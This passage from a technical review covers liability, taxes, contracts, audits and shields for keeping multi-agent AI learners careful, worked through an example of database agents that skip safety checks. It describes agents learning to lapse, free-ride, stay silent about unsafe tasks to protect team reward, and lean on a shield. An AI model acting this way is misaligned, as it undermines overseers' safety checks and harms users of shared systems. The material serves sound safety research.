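| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A would pay 1,500 of a 2,000 loss and B would pay 500. An agent whose action adds nothing in any order pays nothing, and agents whose actions have the same effects pay the same. For the twenty identical database agents, dividing the loss in proportion to these values therefore produces the conduct-based rule described earlier, in which only the careless agents share the loss.

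In a stochastic game, an accident may result from a long series of actions. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, start from a record of what each agent did before a crash. For each step, they calculate how likely the crash would have been if a group of agents had chosen the safest action while the others acted as they did. They assume that everyone behaves safely from the next step on. They repeat this for every group, add up the results over all steps, and use the Shapley value to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1.

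They tested the method on three simulated crashes based on scenarios from the US road safety agency. In the first, a car that hit a pedestrian received all the responsibility, and the car driving beside it received none. In the second, a vehicle that hit a truck while merging onto a highway also received all the responsibility. In the third, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, and each received half.

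The equal split shows a weakness in using the method to assign liability. Either vehicle could have avoided the crash by stopping, but a court would also ask whether the rider had any duty to stop for a car making a U-turn. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and social norms.

The number of groups to consider also doubles with each added agent. For larger systems, Niu and colleagues therefore suggest first dropping agents who could not have reduced the risk enough by changing only their own action. This shortcut reintroduces the flaw of the but-for test. If two lapses were each enough to cause the accident, neither agent could have reduced the risk alone, so the shortcut drops both, whereas the full method would give each of them half.

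Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, judge the agents' strategies instead of a single record of events. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. The calculation assumes that any car whose choice is not being examined tries to stop.

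| Cars that choose not to brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's decision not to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if the second car brakes, and 0.8 if it doesn't. The average, 0.64, is the first car's degree of responsibility. The second car's is 0.24. The two add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars had braked.

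The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. Using this as a liability rule could discourage investment in safety, even though it seems fair after a crash. If the first car had perfect brakes and still didn't use them, its responsibility would rise to 0.8. An owner who expects the car to sometimes be careless would therefore have a reason to avoid better brakes.

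Mu and Najib also show how to find equilibria among agents that weigh their responsibility as well as their rewards. For many kinds of goals, the memory this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the computation may take a very long time. With twenty agents, calculating one agent's responsibility involves 524,288 possible groups of the other nineteen. The method also assumes that each agent's strategy depends only on the current state and that the investigator knows this strategy, but a log records only what an agent did, not how likely it was to do something else.

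### Agents that cannot pay

Liability deters a company only to the extent that it can pay damages. Suppose a check costs 50 and the other nineteen agents are careful. A lapse costs the group an expected 400, but a company that can pay the others no more than 100 would lose at most 200 in an accident, including its own loss of 100. Its expected cost is 40, less than the cost of the check, so it skips the check. Liability would make it careful only if it could pay the others at least 150.

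The problem is worst when only one agent is careless, because it owes the others 1,900. If nineteen are careless, they owe the one careful agent 100 between them, or about 5 each. Compulsory insurance or a deposit could guarantee larger payments. A charge for each lapse, whether or not it did damage, could be far smaller than the damages after an accident, but someone would have to detect the lapses that caused no harm.

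When an agent can't pay its share of the damages after an accident, the liability rule helps determine who covers it. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any liable injurer, who can then try to recover the excess from the others. A solvent injurer may end up paying for an insolvent one. Under several liability, each injurer owes only its own share, and the victim bears whatever an insolvent injurer can't pay. Nearly 40 US states have changed their rules on multiple injurers, according to Guttel and colleagues, mainly by replacing joint and several liability with several liability. The cost can also fall on business partners. When the airbag maker Takata filed for bankruptcy, carmakers eventually had to help pay for the recalls of its faulty airbags.

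### Too much care

Liability can also make agents too careful. Guttel and colleagues describe two factories on a lake, each able to stop its own pollution with a filter that costs 6. Contamination would cause harm worth 10. If either factory's waste alone is enough to contaminate the lake, preventing the harm takes both filters and costs 12, so it is better to install neither. But if one factory installs a filter, the other would be liable for the full 10 without one, so it prefers to pay 6 for its own. It is therefore an equilibrium for both factories to install filters, and also an equilibrium for neither to install one.

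Under strict liability, the wasteful outcome can be the only equilibrium. If the first factory's filter costs 4 and the second's costs 8, the first always installs its filter, because it would otherwise owe at least 5. The second then pays 8 to avoid owing 10. Changing how the factories divide the damages when both pollute doesn't remove the wasteful equilibrium, because a factory with a filter owes nothing.

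The same thing can happen with the database. If a check costs 150, it costs 3,000 for every agent to check, which is more than the expected loss of 1,977 if none do. But when the others all check, an agent that stops faces an expected liability of 400, so it keeps checking. Guttel and colleagues propose a defence for such cases that would let an injurer escape liability for negligence by showing that the precaution was worth taking only because others had taken excessive care.

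When one precaution is enough, shared liability can instead lead to too little care. If the lake became contaminated only when both factories polluted, one filter would prevent a harm of 10 at a cost of 6. But if neither factory installed a filter, each would owe only 5, so neither would spend 6 on one. Guttel and Leshem also find that strictly liable injurers who pay in proportion to their carelessness take too little care when their precautions can replace each other, and too much when the precautions work only in combination. To correct this, a court would have to know which of the two cases it faced.

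### Harm with no clear injurer

An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so a legal claim has to be made against a person or company. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes the main grounds for such claims under US law. A company that uses an agent may be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it. If the law treats the agent like an employee, the company may also be liable for the agent's own wrongs, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If the law treats the agent as a defective product, its supplier may be strictly liable.

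The choice matters when all twenty agents are copies of one model and skip a check because of the same flaw. Each company may have chosen and supervised its agent reasonably, so a negligence rule might find no company at fault. The supplier could fix all twenty at once, and would have a strong reason to if it had to pay for the whole loss. But Gabison and Xian point out that suppliers can't foresee every use of their agents and may not want to accept such open-ended risk. They suggest that suppliers and users divide the risk by contract, once courts or legislators have settled who is initially liable.

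Sometimes no single agent could have been sure of preventing the harm. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of three factories that must each dump waste into a river on one day out of three. The fish die if all three choose the same day. Without any rule, no factory can choose a day that is certain to be safe.

Banning factory A from dumping on the first day is enough to ensure that someone is always responsible if the fish die. If all three factories dump on the first day, A has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, B and C are both responsible, because either could have saved the fish by choosing the first day, as long as A obeyed the law. The factories keep most of their freedom to arrange their own schedules. Ruling out the harm completely would require three bans, one for each day.

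A company could use the same idea when it assigns duties to its agents. In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2024) argue that making one person responsible can solve a team's free-rider problem. Naming one safety lead also improved the language-model teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis test. In large systems, finding the fewest restrictions that always leave someone responsible may be difficult. Shi and Naumov prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, although fast approximations exist. Their model leaves out incentives, so it can't predict whether the agent it identifies as responsible will take care.

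## Ways to keep learning agents careful

Liability rules are designed for agents who know what they will owe. A reinforcement learner discovers a penalty only by receiving it, so the timing of the penalty matters as well as its size. In the earlier example of ten learners, a check reduces a learner's reward by 0.3, and a lapse causes an accident 1% of the time. If the trainer deducts 1 from a learner's reward for every lapse, the learner needs only a few tries to find that lapsing earns less reward than checking. If the trainer instead deducts 100 only when a lapse causes an accident, the average penalty per lapse is the same, but 37% of learners won't encounter it in their first 100 lapses. Penalizing every lapse makes care easier to learn, provided the trainer can detect lapses and knows how much to deduct.

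### A planner that learns the tax

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes people pay for the harm they do to others. LOPT, the method that Hua and colleagues propose, trains a central planner to find such a tax by trial and error. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The planner observes the state of the whole system and every agent's action.
2. It sets a tax rate θ and an allowance rate δ for each agent.
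3. Each agent pays the share θ of its reward into a pool and receives the share δ of the pool.
4. The agents learn from their adjusted rewards, while the planner learns from the sum of their original rewards.

The adjustment to agent i's reward r_i is therefore

−θ_i r_i + δ_i Σ θ_j r_j

with the sum running over all agents. A penalty in the planner's training discourages it from collecting more than it pays out, or the reverse.

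Suppose one of the ten learners lapses while the others check. It earns 10 in that step and each of the others earns 9.7, but its lapse costs the other nine an expected 4.1 in future earnings. The planner could tax the careless agent at 41% and divide the proceeds among the careful ones, leaving the careless agent with 5.9 and each careful agent with about 10.2.

The ideal tax in Hua and colleagues' theory equals their measure of an externality, the net loss to the group from one agent's action if all the others act optimally. As printed, their formula adds this loss to the agent's reward, which would reward agents for doing harm, so the tax needs the opposite sign. In the one-round example with a 20% risk and a check that lowers the agent's reward by 10, each careless agent would owe 190, even if all ten were careless and one more check was worth only 27 to the group. The ideal tax is therefore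 a conduct-based charge, and universal carelessness would not be an equilibrium under it.

Hua and colleagues tested the planner in two simulated games. In Escape Room, an agent earns 10 by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of which pulls the lever, or 8 with three agents, two of which pull it. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to cooperate. With the planner, agents learned to escape in a single step. An earlier method, in which agents learn to reward each other directly, came close to the best total but was less stable.

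In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from the water, but they earn nothing for clearing it. On small maps, two agents with a planner came close to the highest possible total reward. On a larger map with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two both cleaned and harvested, and two only harvested. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner large allowances.

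Pulling the lever and clearing waste both resemble precautions, since one agent bears the burden and others benefit, but their effects are far more predictable than those of a database check. The planner also has to learn from actual rewards. It observes all ten agents' lapses and counts the whole group's loss, so it has clearer evidence for care once accidents occur. Until then it has no reason to tax lapses, and its failure to do so affects all ten agents at once.

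The planner also needs to see the whole system and every action, which separate companies may not allow. Hua and colleagues list as future work a decentralised version that needs less computing. Their proofs leave out how agents influence one another, whereas in the care game the value of a check depends on what the other agents do.

### Charging for the effect on others

Ng and colleagues describe a different way to set the charge, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Before each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible combination of actions. The mechanism chooses the combination a* with the highest total value, and agent i pays

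max over a of Σ v_j(a) − Σ v_j(a*)

where both sums cover every agent except i, and v_j is the value that agent j reported. The payment is the difference between the best the others could have done if i's wishes didn't count and what they actually get.

Suppose a company with an urgent deadline would gain 30 by skipping a check, after allowing for its own expected loss. Skipping the check has a 2% chance of costing each of the other nine companies 100, so their combined expected loss is 18. The mechanism lets the company skip the check and charges it 18. If the company would gain only 10, the mechanism requires the check. The company could still skip it by claiming a gain of 30, but it would then pay 18 to gain 10.

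The mechanism keeps the 18, so the other companies get no compensation. Reporting also becomes unwieldy because ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations to value.

When agents interact over many steps, each agent's report has to include the later effects of each action. Ng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an agent's best choice in this setting if the others are honest too and everyone knows how the environment works. They also describe a controller that learns the environment by exploring. It estimates the best policy for the whole group and for the group without each agent in turn, and bases each agent's charge on the difference.

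Truthfulness is harder to secure when agents are still learning what they value. In the database example, companies that have not yet seen an accident may honestly report that an unchecked command does them no harm, and the mechanism will then allow the lapse without charge.

An operator that can't work out the right charge can limit the amount of harm instead. Ng and colleagues give an example in which two oil refineries would emit 302,664 tons of greenhouse gas a day if emissions were free and 28,682 at a price of $190 a ton. Instead of setting a price, a regulator could issue 15,000 permits and let the refineries bid for them.

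Permits suit threshold systems particularly well. In the earlier example, the database could survive four lapses at once, but the group did best when seven agents were careful. In each round, an operator could sell three permits to skip the check. The sale would also determine which agents may lapse, which identical agents could not settle by choosing independently. The operator would still have to detect agents that lapse without a permit.

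### Contracts between learners

Agents can also arrange transfers themselves. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a negotiation stage to a Markov game. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents based on the state and everyone's actions. If all the others accept, the contract applies automatically for the rest of the game; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

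In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Under a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so both players would accept the contract because it gets them −1 each instead of −2.

A similar contract would work for the ten database agents when a check costs 25 and universal carelessness is the only equilibrium. Suppose every agent that lapses must pay 23, divided equally among the other nine. If all the others lapse, a check saves an agent the 23 and reduces its expected loss by 2.7, for a total of 25.7, which is more than the check costs. Checking is worth even more when the others are careful. Every agent therefore checks, nobody pays the 23, and each agent is about 64 better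 off than under universal carelessness.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the full state and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every Markov perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the database example, it could demand a signing fee of up to 64 from each of the other nine agents, or almost 580 in total, because they would be no worse off than without a contract.

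Such a demanding offer may be fragile when agents are still learning. An agent that slightly underestimates the contract's value will refuse it, and one refusal cancels the contract for everyone. The advantage of the veto is that no agent can stay outside the contract while the others commit to being careful.

The contract also needs evidence of lapses. The state alone is enough if each agent's departure from the plan leads to a recognisably different next state. But most lapses leave the database in the same state as a check would, so the contract would need a log of who checked.

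Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including Cleanup, a harvesting game and a traffic merge. They developed a training procedure for contracting, called MOCA, because ordinary learning had practical problems. In Cleanup and the harvesting game, agents trained with MOCA did about as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose every agent's actions and was given the same amount of training. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning with contracts also came close to the best result in several games.

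### Paying others to take care

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people affected by an externality can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. The usual version of this argument assumes that both sides know what is at stake. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, asked whether bargaining still works when both sides have to learn this.

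In this model, an upstream player's action affects a downstream player's reward, but not the reverse. Without payments, an upstream player that learns successfully settles on the action that is best for itself. If that action conflicts with the common interest, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the downstream player learns.

The downstream player can prevent this by offering payments. The algorithm, BELGIC, first finds the lowest payment that will persuade the upstream player to take each action. It offers a fixed amount for many rounds, then raises or lowers the offer depending on how often the upstream player accepts, halving the range of possible payments each time. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds the action that gives the downstream player the most after payment.

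Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then falls towards zero. When the upstream player uses a standard learning algorithm, halving the guaranteed bound on that loss takes 16 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simulation with ten actions and five million rounds, the upstream firm settled on a production level of 5 without payments and 8 with them, which was the best level for the two firms combined.

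If a database check costs 25 and the other agents are careful, the agent that makes it gets back only 20, so a payment slightly above 5 is enough to persuade it. The check also saves every other agent 20, so any one of them would gain by paying, but each would prefer that another agent pay. Agents can therefore free-ride on the payments too. Scheid and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work.

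When accidents are rare, a payer learns what a check is worth slowly, because it has to see accidents to find out. It can discover the price of a check much faster, because the other agent accepts or refuses each offer. However, an agent that understood the procedure might refuse low offers to drive up the price.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends this approach to environments whose state changes. In the accompanying simulation, one Q-learner moves along a line towards a goal. A fast action creates a lot of pollution, a slow one creates less, and a detour takes the agent extra time but reduces the built-up pollution. Pollution harms only a second party, which can pay the agent but can't act in the environment.

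The agent nearly always took the fast action without payments, and pollution accumulated. When it received a fixed subsidy for the detour, it took more detours, pollution fell and total welfare rose. But Helou set the subsidy in advance to offset the agent's cost, so the simulation doesn't test the proposed procedure for learning the right payment. The simulation also has only one acting agent, so it can't show whether a subsidy would move a group out of a careless equilibrium. And the theory assumes that learners keep returning to every state, which would be impossible if an accident permanently destroyed the database.

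### Audits that fail to change a silent team

Taxes, contracts and subsidies are meant to align an agent's reward with the group's. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) show in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* that agents can fail to learn to act carefully even when they all share one reward.

In their game, several agents witness each task and any one of them can stop it by reporting, which makes it a best-shot game. The team is rewarded for completed tasks, whether safe or not, so a report that stops an unsafe task lowers everyone's reward. The lapse in this game is staying silent about unsafe work. To counter the incentive to do so, an auditor checks agents at random and fines those who stayed silent.

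Suppose that each task has k witnesses, and that all agents follow one shared policy, staying silent with probability p. Each makes its own random choice, so a task goes ahead with probability p^k. Let B be the total reward for completing all the unsafe tasks, and D the total expected cost of silence, including fines, when everyone is silent. The team's expected reward is then

J(p) = Bp^k − Dp

The reward is J(0) = 0 if everyone reports and J(1) = B − D if everyone stays silent. When D is greater than B, the reward for silence is negative, so the auditor has made reporting the best policy.

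But training usually changes a policy by small steps in whatever direction raises the expected reward. That direction depends on the slope

J′(p) = kBp^(k − 1) − D

At universal silence the slope is kB − D. If D is less than kB, it is positive, so a slight increase in reporting lowers the reward and training pushes the team back towards silence. Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate this with B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4:

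| Probability of silence | Reward from completed tasks | Cost of silence | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 99% | 0.961 | 1.485 | −0.524 |
| 72% | 0.269 | 1.08 | −0.811 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.75 | −0.688 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each witness starts reporting 1% of the time, nearly 4% of tasks stop, because each has four chances of being reported. The cost of silence falls by only 1%. Further reports by witnesses of the same task would save fines without losing any more reward, but such overlaps are rare while the team is mostly silent. Training leads to reporting only if the team starts below the turning point,

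p* = (D / kB)^(1/(k − 1))

which is about 72% in this example.

Putting the witnesses of each task under separate policies can reduce the auditing needed to escape the trap of mutual silence. An auditor can concentrate fines on one group of agents until reporting is better for that group whatever the others do. Once that group reports, other agents no longer gain by staying silent about the tasks it witnesses, so smaller fines are enough to make the next group report. In one symmetrical family of games, the minimum auditing needed to guarantee reporting is exactly k times as great under a fully shared policy as under separate ones.

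Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. They used 24 networks, each with 64 agents, 128 tasks, and four or eight witnesses per task. They trained each arrangement twice on each network. The agents began almost silent, reporting about once in 80,000 choices. A run counted as fully recovered if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks went ahead. All the arrangements below had the same audits.

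| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses of each task in separate policy groups | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| Groups of the same sizes, with members shuffled | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| One shared policy, independent choices | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One shared policy, one random choice for everyone | Below 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points compared with shuffled groups (95% interval: 21 to 45 points). Part of this gap arose because the researchers had designed the audits for the separated groups. When the shuffled groups received audits designed for them, the gap narrowed to 26.03 points. When both arrangements also had twice the audit budget, it was 4.78 points and could have been due to chance.

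The low recovery rate is more worrying, because the audits met the theoretical condition for recovery on all 24 networks. That condition assumes exact calculations of how the reward changes, whereas PPO estimates these changes from samples. The typical starting policy had an 82% chance of producing no report about an unsafe task in a training batch, so it often had nothing to learn from. On a subset of networks, training four times as long raised the number of recovered runs from 8 to 14 out of 24.

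A common random choice worked because it made all agents report or stay silent together, so the reward became (B − D)p. This reward falls steadily as silence increases, so there is no trap. However, the witnesses are no longer independent, so if the shared policy misjudges an unsafe task, nobody reports it.

Changing when the fine applies can also remove the trap. Casheekar and Tangirala compare two ways of applying a total fine of 1.5, with two witnesses, no other costs and B = 1. If silence itself is fined, the expected reward is p² − 1.5p. If silence is fined only when the unsafe task goes ahead, the expected reward is −0.5p². Less silence is then always better, because one report cancels both agents' fines. They don't claim that this works with several tasks or other costs.

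### The same trap in a weakest-link system

In a weakest-link system, one careful agent among careless ones prevents nothing, so an outcome-based charge has the opposite effect. Suppose n agents share a policy that lapses with probability p, and each lapse saves c. If at least one agent lapses, the group's expected loss is H. When the agents all learn from the group's total reward, that reward is

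G(p) = ncp − H[1 − (1 − p)^n]

and its slope is

n[c − H(1 − p)^(n − 1)]

When every agent is careless, the slope is nc, which is positive however large H is. With ten agents, a check that lowers an agent's reward by 10, and a 20% risk that each agent loses 100, H is 200. The group is then 100 worse off if everyone is careless than if everyone is careful, yet training leads to universal carelessness whenever the policy initially lapses more than about 28% of the time. The negligence externality can't be the cause, because each agent's reward already includes everyone's loss.

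Raising the charge for accidents makes H larger, which moves the turning point but never removes the trap. A charge for each lapse removes the trap if it is greater than c, which is 10 in this example. The slope is then negative everywhere, so training leads to care from any starting point. Once the group is careful, the trainer could remove the charge, because the threat of losing 200 is enough to keep the agents careful as long as lapses stay rare.

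Giving each agent its own policy doesn't help here, because none of them gains by being the first to check. The trainer would have to charge at least nine of the ten for their lapses. The tenth would then become careful without a charge, since its check alone would decide whether the system was exposed. A common random choice does work here, as it did in the reporting game. The reward becomes (nc − H)p, and training leads to care whenever the group is better off with every agent careful.

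### Constraints and who gives way

Trainers can also limit carelessness directly. In a constrained Markov game, agents maximise their expected rewards while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, such as the number of accidents or lapses, below a limit. A common method subtracts λ times this quantity from the reward. The training program raises λ while the agents exceed the limit and lowers it while they are below it. λ is in effect a tax rate that the program sets, so the trainer only has to choose an acceptable level of risk.

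If the constraint counts accidents, λ may stay near zero through a long run of luck and then jump after one bad step. A constraint on lapses gives steadier feedback, but someone has to decide how many lapses are acceptable.

A limit on the group's total risk also doesn't determine which agents must be careful. Suppose a lapse has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and the operator allows a total risk of 2% per step. Two of the ten agents can then lapse at once. Any of the 45 pairs can form an equilibrium, because the two that lapse have no reason to stop and the other eight can't join them without breaking the limit. Agents that learn to lapse early may therefore leave the burden of care to the rest.

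A shared λ isn't enough if the agents are identical, because all ten prefer to lapse when it is slightly too low and to check when it is slightly too high. Fast learners could swing between the two. If all ten lapsed in a fifth of the steps, the average risk would be about 1.9%, within the limit, but the risk in those steps would be 9.6%. In a system that fails when five agents lapse together, this would be far more dangerous than a steady two lapses per step. The operator can avoid the problem by applying the limit to each step separately and assigning turns.

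A shield is a separate program that checks the agents' proposed actions before they run. It compares the combination of actions with a model of what is safe and, if the combination is unsafe, replaces one or more of them. For example, a database shield could block any deletion when there is no recent backup, even if the agent that issued the command had not learned to be careful.

In a weakest-link system, the shield has to correct every lapse, so no agent can be exempt. When the system can tolerate some lapses, the shield may have to choose which agents to correct. In the threshold example, four of the ten agents can safely lapse. If a fifth proposes to lapse, the shield must make one of the five check.

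Suppose the shield chooses at random which agents to correct, and each corrected agent loses the usual 10 for the check. An agent that proposes a lapse then loses 10 only when it is corrected, rather than every time, so all ten agents will learn to propose lapses. The shield will correct six of them each time, and each agent will lose 6 on average. This is less than the 10 each would lose if all ten proposed checks, but the agents will have learned to be careless, and all ten will lapse at once if the shield fails.

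A fee for every correction would give agents their own reason to check. If the shield chooses at random which agent to correct, the fee would have to be more than 40 to deter a fifth agent from proposing a lapse, because that agent would have only a one in five chance of being corrected. A fixed order of priority avoids the need for such a large fee. If the shield always corrects the lowest-ranked agents first, the top four can learn to lapse and the other six gain nothing by proposing to. The operator could rotate the ranking to share the work of checking, as long as each agent can see its current rank. The operator would still need to charge a small fee so that the six prefer proposing a check to waiting for the shield to impose one.
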